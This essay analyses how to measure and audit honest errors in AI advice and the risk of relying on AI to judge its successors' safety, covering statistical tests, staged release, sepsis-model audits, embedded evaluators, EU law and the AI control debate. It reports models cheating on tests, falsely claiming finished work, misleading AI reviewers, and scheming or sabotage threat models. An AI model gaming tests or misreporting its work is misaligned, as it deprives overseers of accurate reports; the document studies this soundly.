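Doctors find out whether patients tolerate a new drug by testing it on a few people, widening its use gradually and recording what happens. Organisations could introduce AI advice the same way. If these methods are good enough, honest advisory error may need no special research.

### The case for ordinary engineering

Shah and colleagues make this argument when they leave mistakes out of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. A mistaken AI isn't an adversary, so they expect standard practices such as testing to work about as well on its mistakes as on human ones. Those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They therefore think AI mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and they name four ways to reduce the risk further:

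- improve the AI's capabilities
- keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes
- use shields, which verify that an AI's actions are safe
- deploy the AI in stages.

Honest error is easier to measure by testing than scheming is, because an honest adviser has no reason to answer a test question differently from a real one, while a scheming AI might behave well whenever it detects a test. An honest adviser's error rate in testing is therefore a fair guide to its error rate in use, provided the test questions resemble the real ones. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which can inflate their scores.

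The rarity of severe harm from human mistakes is weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues concede that such harm is rare partly because they define "severe" as bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Its rarity may also depend on human advisers making different mistakes. If 1% of doctors hold some false belief, the rest treat similar patients differently, so somebody may notice that the other doctors' patients do better. That comparison is lost if all the doctors consult one model whose advice reflects the false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a similar problem in finance, where several AI systems that misread the same news could set off a sudden crash.

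Human advisers have sometimes shared a mistake, with terrible results. For decades, doctors and childcare books in many countries told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, estimated that a systematic review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. The advice was sincere, and it took about 20 years to change. Ordinary safety practices did badly because so many advisers were wrong in the same way, as is normal when millions of people consult one model.

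The four remedies also need some adjustment for advice. Better capabilities help directly, because a more accurate model is wrong less often. But if the harmful error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while use grows from 10,000 decisions to 200,000, the number of harmful answers doubles from 100 to 200. That may still be an improvement if the new users would have made more mistakes on their own.

A developer who decides where an AI is installed can fairly easily keep it out of extreme-stakes situations. With a general chatbot, a rule against such use has to bind the official making the decision, who could ask the chatbot on a phone.

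Shields need the largest change. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it isn't aware that the line needs maintenance. A shield could compare each of the agent's instructions with the line's current limit and block the unsafe ones. If the AI is only an adviser, it tells an operator that the line can carry the load, and the operator raises the load. A shield on the AI then has no instructions to check, but a limit on the operator's equipment would still work. Some hospital infusion pumps, for example, refuse a dose above a set maximum, whether the mistake came from an AI or a nurse.

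Staged deployment works only if somebody notices the harm while few people are using the system, so it is poorly suited to severe harm. Shah and colleagues themselves write that developers can't wait to see severe risks happen before deciding how to prevent them. Staged deployment is better suited to mistakes that do moderate damage and show up early, which probably describes most bad advice.

### What a clean test shows

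Suppose a hospital tests an adviser on 3,000 past cases and finds no harmful errors. If the true harmful error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

**(1 − p)^3,000**

An adviser with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without an error. A hospital that finds no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. It can't be confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, because an adviser with that rate would pass the same test 22% of the time. In general, if n cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

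How many clean cases are enough depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs t times as much as a right answer gains, the advice is worth following only when its error rate is below 1/(1 + t). By the rule of three, showing this takes about

**3 × (1 + t)**

clean cases. For the earlier oracle, whose good advice brings +1 and bad advice −20, that is only 63. If a wrong answer would do a million times as much harm as a right one does good, it is three million. For the decisions that matter most, there are usually nowhere near that many comparable cases.

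An audit that finds no errors can still miss a high error rate on unusual, high-stakes questions. If these make up 1% of all questions, a random sample of 3,000 cases contains about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate on such questions is probably below 10%. A hospital could instead review 1,500 unusual cases and 1,500 ordinary ones. Finding no errors would then show that the rate is probably below 0.2% in each group, for the same number of reviews.

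Repeated cases about one drug add less evidence than the same number of cases about different drugs. A model that has learned something false about a drug will probably repeat the error every time somebody asks about it. If the 3,000 cases cover only 50 drugs, and the model is either always right or always wrong about each, the test provides about as much evidence as 50 cases. The hospital can then conclude only that the model is probably wrong about fewer than 6% of drugs.

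Test questions also tend to be more complete and accurate than real ones. An examiner includes every fact a candidate needs, but the child's record listed "44 kg" instead of "44 pounds", and the man who took bromide may never have mentioned that he planned to eat it. Past cases from hospital files are better in this respect, although they leave things out too.

### Releasing an adviser in stages

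Suppose the same adviser goes into general use and gives a million answers a day. A harmful error rate of 1 in 1,000, which the clean test only just ruled out, would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the results of following the advice take 30 days to appear, the adviser gives 30,000 harmful answers before the first results arrive. If, as assumed earlier, people act on 60% of harmful answers and somebody catches half of those in time, 9,000 people come to harm.

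A staged release can reduce the number of people harmed to a handful. The developer could allow 10,000 answers on one day, then stop and wait a month. We would expect ten harmful answers and three people harmed. If somebody followed up every case, the chance of finding at least one error would be over 99.99%.

A staged release must pause at each stage for longer than the results take to arrive. If a release starts at 10,000 answers a day and doubles daily, it passes a million a day on the eighth day, three weeks before anyone learns how the first day's advice turned out. Developers will find a month's pause unattractive because it also withholds 999 good answers for every harmful one. The pause would not be worthwhile for recipes, but it seems quite reasonable for a new way of choosing chemotherapy.

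Early users may also differ from later ones. If the first stage takes place in a teaching hospital, specialists there may correct errors that a rural clinic would act on. A developer can partly avoid this by choosing the first users at random from everyone who will eventually use the adviser.

### How to audit results

An outcome audit compares past advice with what later happened. It continues the testing after release, with real questions and real consequences:

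1. *Log the advice.* The organisation records the question, the information the model had, the exact answer and the model's version.
2. *Log the decision.* Someone notes whether people followed the advice, changed it or rejected it.
3. *Wait for the result.* The organisation decides in advance which results to collect and when, so that nobody can later pick the flattering ones.
4. *Compare.* Reviewers examine each case and judge whether the advice was right, given what happened.
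5. *Correct.* The developer fixes the error and warns people who received the same answer, and the count starts again for the new version.

Without the log, a fairly common error can be impossible to find. Suppose 5% of patients get worse whatever the advice, and bad advice makes another 1 in 1,000 worse. An organisation that only counted how many patients got worse would be comparing 5.1% with 5.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 750,000 patients with the advice and as many without it. Reviewers who can read each answer alongside its result could find the same problem in a few thousand cases.

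Missing results can ruin an audit, because people who come to harm are often the hardest to reach. Suppose an organisation loses track of 150 of 3,000 patients and finds no harm among the other 2,850. If ten of the missing patients stopped replying because the advice had made them seriously ill, the true rate of serious harm is 1 in 300.

The comparison is also difficult when the result depends on the advice. If an adviser recommends against surgery and everyone complies, nobody learns what surgery would have done. Deciding some randomly chosen cases without the AI gives reviewers a fair comparison. This is ethical only when people don't yet know whether decisions are better with or without the AI.

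### When audits can prevent harm

An audit can't prevent the errors that happen before its results lead to a correction. If errors occur at a steady rate, the largest share of them that it can prevent is

**1 − (W + D + C) / T**

- W is the time until the model has made enough errors for somebody to see a problem.
- D is the delay between the advice and its result.
- C is the time it takes to correct the model.
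- T is how long people use that version of the model.

If the three delays add up to more than T, the share is zero. The table uses invented figures for a model that people use for one year, with a harmful error rate of 1 in 1,000. It assumes that three errors are enough to show a problem.

| Advice about | Answers a day | Days until three errors (W) | Days until results (D) | Days to correct (C) | Errors an audit could prevent |
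|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 98% |
| Choice of antibiotic | 1,000 | 3 | 14 | 30 | 87% |
| A rare disease | 2 | 1,500 | 30 | 30 | None |
| Pensions | 1,000 | 3 | 7,300 | 30 | None |

Audits work well for delivery routes and antibiotics because the decisions are frequent and the results arrive quickly. For the rare disease, hospitals could pool their records. If together they recorded 200 answers a day, three errors would appear in 15 days, and the preventable share would rise from zero to 79%. Pooling won't help with pensions, because the results take too long to arrive. Reviewers would have to check something available sooner, such as whether the adviser calculated the fees correctly.

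T may be only a few months for leading AI models. Saeri, Graham and colleagues observe in *Unmitigated?* (2026) that AI systems change so quickly that the frequency and severity of past incidents aren't enough to predict future harm. If an audit finishes after a new version has replaced the one it examined, its results can still guide testing of the new version, but they no longer measure the error rate that users face.

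Audits are also more useful when people can reverse the harm. An audit that finds a tax error helps past users, who can get refunds, as well as future ones, but an audit that finds a patient had the wrong operation can help only future patients. If a decision is both irreversible and the only one of its kind, such as whether to release a self-replicating organism, there are no past results to learn from and no later cases to protect. People can check the adviser's record on other questions, but that record is useful only to the extent that those questions are similar.

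### Two audits of medical systems

The best-known audit of an automated adviser is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It tested a sepsis warning system used by hundreds of American hospitals and supplied by Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software. The audit covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

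Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the system raised no alert in 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis, so it also wasted a lot of attention. A warning could have made the most difference for patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics, but the system identified sepsis in such patients in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

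Wong and colleagues also found that, 63% of the time, the system would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

This case is nearly ideal for an outcome audit because the system logged every score and sepsis becomes apparent within days. The hospital had about 56 cases in an average week, so it could have estimated from one week's records that the system was missing between 55% and 79% of them. Yet the study appeared 20 months after the last patient it covered, a delay evidently not caused by a lack of data. In 2022 Epic overhauled the system, changed how it defined the start of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it.

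*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only the scores the system gave before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test they order when they already suspect an infection. On those scores, the system's ability to distinguish patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't was close to chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors were already worried. An auditor therefore has to compare advice with the information available before people acted, or the adviser will get credit for repeating what those people already suspected.

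A more recent audit had a better result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used a tool built on an OpenAI language model, which read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of records from clinicians with and without the tool, and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

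The reviewers judged records rather than patients' health. When the researchers asked patients how they were, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would have needed about 24,000 patients in each group, more than it had, for a good chance of confirming a difference that small. OpenAI staff also took part in the research. Even so, the clinics now have much better grounds for relying on this tool than the American hospitals had for relying on Epic's, because the researchers compared care with and without it.

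### What outside auditors examine

AI companies have recently given outsiders far more access to their systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, whose tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

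OpenAI has chosen four assessors to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training awards points (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training (plans quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

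None of these published plans includes measuring how often users get wrong advice. Accenture's task of evaluating models is broad enough to include this measurement, and Accenture has experience of how businesses use AI, but Anthropic doesn't list it. METR's reports on Anthropic so far don't cover it either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses what the company wrote about misalignment.

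Policy researchers have similar priorities. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. The accuracy of advice could be a fourth area, but GovAI focuses on risks from companies' internal use of AI.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes earlier external testing that looks closer to checking advice. Biology experts tried out their own scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice. But the purpose was to find out whether the model could help somebody do harm, so accurate guidance was a warning sign, and a model that sincerely gave bad laboratory advice would look safer.

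This focus makes sense because access is scarce and only people inside the company can examine training runs and unreleased models, whereas anyone can test a released model's accuracy from outside, as many universities do. But outsiders also can't see what people ask the model, how it answers or what users later report. Assessors inside the company could draw a random sample of 3,000 medical conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and have doctors check the answers, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes per conversation. This would measure how often the answers are wrong rather than how much harm they cause, but outside tests can't measure even the error rate in real conversations.

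The limits on publication might matter less for such a study. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative about research speed, to avoid helping competitors. An error rate on drug doses would give competitors little technical help, though it could embarrass the company. Restrictions on talking to staff could be a bigger problem. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who could point out what an assessor has missed. An employee who handles complaints may already have a list of topics on which the model misleads people.

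Until somebody does this work, the new programmes could give false reassurance, unless the assessors state in their summaries that they didn't measure accuracy.

### Incident reports and EU law

The EU AI Act requires something like an outcome audit for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", so it can cover bad advice that a person chose to follow.

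Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules delays them in practice until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. But the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required makers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, to report serious incidents since 2021.

General chatbots come under a different rule. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That rule could cover a case like the bromide poisoning if it happened in Europe today. But the developer would first have to learn of the case, and the Act would not require a patient who used a chatbot privately, or the doctors who treated him, to tell the company.

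Incident reports can reveal that a kind of error exists, which is often enough to justify a warning, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database. Cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checking made up a sustained share of entries over the past decade. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how often people followed AI advice safely. Counting only serious incidents also leaves out small losses. If a wrong answer about a tax allowance costs each of 100,000 people €50, the total is €5 million, but no single case looks serious enough to report.

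Unless the law requires disclosure, outsiders learn little about such problems. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. They see reason to expect more from mandatory disclosure, because when the UK required listed companies to report their carbon emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. A duty to publish error rates might have a comparable effect on AI advice, although a company can measure its emissions far more easily than it can track what happened to everyone who took its chatbot's advice.

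The Act's rule on records may matter as much as its reporting deadlines to organisations that want to audit results. Any organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to find out whether an antibiotic worked, but a hospital that wants to know whether its AI gave good advice about cancer treatment will need to keep the logs for years.

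## AI advice on whether the next AI is safe

Auditing the outcomes of AI advice prevents harm only if the results arrive while people can still act on them. They may arrive too late when an AI company uses that advice to decide whether to release its next model. If an AI system sincerely but wrongly advises that the new model is safe, the mistake may not become clear until nobody can switch the model off.

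*Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) describes automated safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. Much of this research is on alignment, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could end in catastrophe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

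In one version of the plan, a company first confirms that its current AI isn't scheming. Human researchers and that AI then study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next model. People do less of the work each time.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because the research looks convincing but contains undetected errors, so the company releases a scheming model that it believes is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: an AI could sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next model, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed.

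### The argument, premise by premise

1. The company needs an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. The estimate has to be low, and it has to be calibrated.
2. Producing it involves tasks with no clear criteria for success. Nobody can measure alignment directly, because that would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how much the results reveal about the real model. They then have to combine many such results into one estimate.
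3. Human judgement of these tasks is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether" although they had no good evidence for it. An AI trained on flawed judgements will make errors that human reviewers tend to overlook.
4. Deployment may come before the error shows. Physicists gave up the aether after later experiments and a better theory. A company that wrongly clears a scheming model may not get to run a later experiment.

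Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AIs would have to do these tasks reliably on the first attempt, and that training them on human approval can't achieve this.

The second premise is convincing for the final estimate, but it doesn't apply to all alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

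Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that designing good tests is becoming the bottleneck. The copies of Claude cheated on the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results then vanished in production. A score near 1 was therefore a poor guide to whether the method would be useful elsewhere, and deciding what a score means is the kind of task that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

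The fourth premise also needs qualifying, because researchers can find many mistakes by testing today's weaker models, which can't do catastrophic harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that methods tested on such models will keep working on models that outperform people. The argument is therefore strongest for the first model capable of irreversible harm.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

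Human alignment researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss.
- AIs make mistakes that people wouldn't. An AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking it.
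- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so their studies are more likely to be wrong together.
- AIs produce far more research, which makes it harder to trace how the studies depend on one another.
- A way to align very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

An example with invented numbers shows how training on approval affects review. Suppose an AI's papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 73 of the 100 errors and miss 27. More training on approval then cuts the obvious errors to 5 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 5 of the 15 errors and miss 10.

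The research has improved, but less than it seems, because the number of errors that reviewers find has fallen by 93% and the number they miss has fallen by only 63%. If training also made the AI's weak arguments more persuasive, and the subtle errors rose from 10 to 30, reviewers would miss 28 errors, one more than at the start. They would find only 7, so they would still think the research had greatly improved.

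The paper's evidence includes dishonest work on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Another copy of the model that trusted such a false report in a safety assessment would be making an honest error, even though the report itself was dishonest.

Wei Dai, in an online comment on handing alignment research to AI, suggests that "innocent" mistakes may be a more serious problem than an AI not really trying, which people notice because it also happens on easy tasks. An AI that tries hard and fails at a very difficult problem may produce an answer that looks good to people and to itself.

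### Ten favourable studies

Safety assessments can also be wrong when every study in them is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and all sharing an assumption. They give no figures for this example.

If the odds that the new model is scheming start out even, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't, then ten favourable results from independent studies multiply the odds that it isn't scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The probability of scheming falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

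Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false. The assumption might be that models behave in tests as they do in real use. If it is false, a scheming model gets favourable results as often as a safe one. The chance of a scheming model getting all ten, relative to a safe model, is

**0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.2008**

The probability of scheming is then 0.2008/1.2008, or about 17%.

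| Favourable studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming with a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

A company that treated the ten studies as independent would put the probability of scheming at one in a thousand, when it was one in six. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely lower the one-in-six figure. Testing the assumption itself would help far more. If that lowered the chance that the assumption was false from 20% to 2%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 2%. Alternatively, five equally informative studies that didn't depend on the assumption would reduce the probability from one in six to about 0.6%.

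The 17% figure supposes that when the assumption is false, scheming models pass the tests as easily as safe models normally do. If a false assumption instead made every model pass only half as often as a safe model normally does, ten passes in a row would be good evidence that the assumption was true, and the probability of scheming would be about 0.1% after all. A company can look for the dangerous tests, which every model passes, by running its tests on a model it has deliberately trained to scheme, though a model that came to scheme by itself might behave differently.

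Some shared assumptions are hard to spot, and a true one can suddenly become false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns to influence its own training, which would invalidate every paper that had ruled this out at the same time. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, compares this to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period in which house prices had only risen to estimate how defaults were correlated.

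The same problem could affect an approach that Anthropic calls Bumpers. The company would look for signs of misalignment in several ways, go back and correct the model if it found any, and repeat this until the signs disappeared. Anthropic hypothesizes that the resulting model would very likely be aligned, though it says it isn't certain. How likely this is depends on whether the checks miss different problems. If they all rely on the model behaving normally when it is being tested, passing several of them is little more evidence of alignment than passing one.

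Another reader in the LessWrong discussion expects people to give AI research less weight because they know it is unreliable. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with millions of AI papers changing people's minds no more than thousands of human ones would. This is a reasonable prediction, but discounting each study separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company treats each favourable result as only 1.1 times as likely from a safe model, instead of twice as likely. Ten studies then leave the probability of scheming at 28%, which is suitably cautious. A hundred studies reduce it to less than 0.01%, and AIs can easily write a hundred. Limiting the combined weight of all studies that share an assumption would be safer.

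### Can people learn to check this research?

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train AIs for tasks that people judge badly, and find open problems in both.

One approach is generalisation, which means training an AI on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For example, a company might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI only learns to predict the results of flawed tests. The company also can't measure whether the skill carried over, because it can't judge the tests the AI designs.

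The other is scalable oversight, such as debate. These methods break a question into smaller ones, some of which still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated, as the ten studies are. Buhl and Pfau had outlined a safety argument based on debate a year earlier, so they are criticising a method they have worked on themselves.

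Using AIs as reviewers helps only partly. Redwood Research reports one researcher's impression that AI write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an unfinished task was complete, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The researcher estimates that, in the worst cases, special prompts and extra reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

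Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader can assess a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by considering the authors' reputation and the quality of the peer review. Scalable oversight helps people judge an AI's work, while studying how its skills generalise, or what happens inside it, helps them judge the process.

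Carlsmith also divides research by how people can check it. Some research aims to improve a number, as in Anthropic's experiment. Some is like ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics eventually settle most arguments. The rest is conceptual, and people can check it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. He regards much alignment research as ordinary science and expects people to be able to check it about as well as they check physics or biology. AIs could then do a huge amount of it, including experiments on how to check conceptual work.

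In one such experiment, a company could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether scalable oversight helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using finished research projects that the AI hasn't seen. These tests would show how often a checking method fails, at least on questions with known answers.

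Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments like these, along with other empirical work, can produce an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts. But he accepts that a safety case for that AI, the argument that it is safe to use, is partly conceptual, because it requires combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. The ten-study example shows how badly this step can go wrong, so his optimism about experiments doesn't fully extend to the judgment of whether the AI is safe. He also notes that a company can try again if a flawed idea ruins its attempt to build a more capable model, but it may not get a second chance after a flawed safety case.

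Scheming would make an AI's safety advice harder to rely on. Code review might catch most accidental bugs but miss those an employee hid on purpose. Scheming AIs might also withhold good research they could have done. Evidence that an AI isn't scheming is therefore valuable, because reviewers then need to catch only honest mistakes and careless work, but it doesn't show where those errors are.

### Slop or scheming

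John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this kind of failure is a more likely route to disaster than scheming. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) starts with a simple two-stage model. First, companies build AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. Later they build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves some hard technical problems.

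In his typical disaster, a company asks the early AI to solve those problems. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't good. The company can't safely build a superintelligence to test the solution, and its staff don't understand the problem well enough to see what is wrong, so they believe they have solved it and go ahead.

In one variation Wentworth describes, researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, and it gives them arguments with subtle loopholes. In another, somebody examines the AI with clever tools and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but this is false reassurance because its solution still doesn't work.

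He considers a 2% to 20% chance that early AI will scheme successfully quite sensible, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources. He therefore expects AI control to have little effect on the total risk.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that this was a reasonable account of its limitations. But he didn't think they justified giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile in its own right. He added that control's proponents had never claimed it was a complete plan, and that it covers some dangers other than scheming as special cases.

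He didn't list those special cases in his reply, but one example would be rerunning a random sample of an AI's experiments to catch sabotage. This will also catch some honest bugs. It won't catch a false assumption that the people checking share with the AI, because the rerun will give the same result.

### Disagreements about probability and about scope

Wentworth and Shlegeris largely agree about the scope of control. Shlegeris regards getting useful research from an AI that isn't scheming as a separate problem, which he also wants people to work on. They disagree about how likely scheming by early AI is to be a serious problem. Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he expected such scheming to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, that Shlegeris expected the opposite, and that they hadn't yet debated the question.

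How much effort to put into control depends on these probabilities and on how much extra work would help. A reader of Wentworth's post made up an example with a 10% risk from early scheming, a 99% risk from superintelligence, and a fixed improvement in the log odds of survival for each billion dollars spent on either, and concluded that both deserve billions. But in this model, the first dollars do about ten times as much good when spent on aligning superintelligence, because the benefit is proportional to the remaining risk. Spending on control becomes equally useful only once the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 10%. This would change if one problem were much easier to make progress on than the other.

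Redwood Research, which developed AI control, also expects sloppy work to be a larger problem than scheming around the time that AI fully automates AI research. It thinks it more likely than Wentworth does that some employees will notice the problem and that remedies will help. In April 2026, it gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks like its own, but thought the problem would very likely persist where experts often disagree and work is hard to check.

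Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit on scope. It says that AIs we rely on to manage these risks must not scheme and must also be wise and competent at confusing work that nobody can easily check. It describes a range between full control and full trust, in which a company could let AIs decide some questions while people decide others, such as whether to release the next model.

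An apparent conflict over automated research also comes mostly from a difference in scope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods could beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the methods were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. The paper contrasts this with the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which need human judgement to evaluate.

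Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance that people can make skill at checkable research carry over to those tasks. Wentworth expects AIs to make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields while still producing slop in alignment, because training on work that is hard to verify rewards answers that suit the evaluators' biases. The machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026 are the kind of breakthrough he predicted, so they are only weak evidence that the same AIs would give sound advice about their successors.
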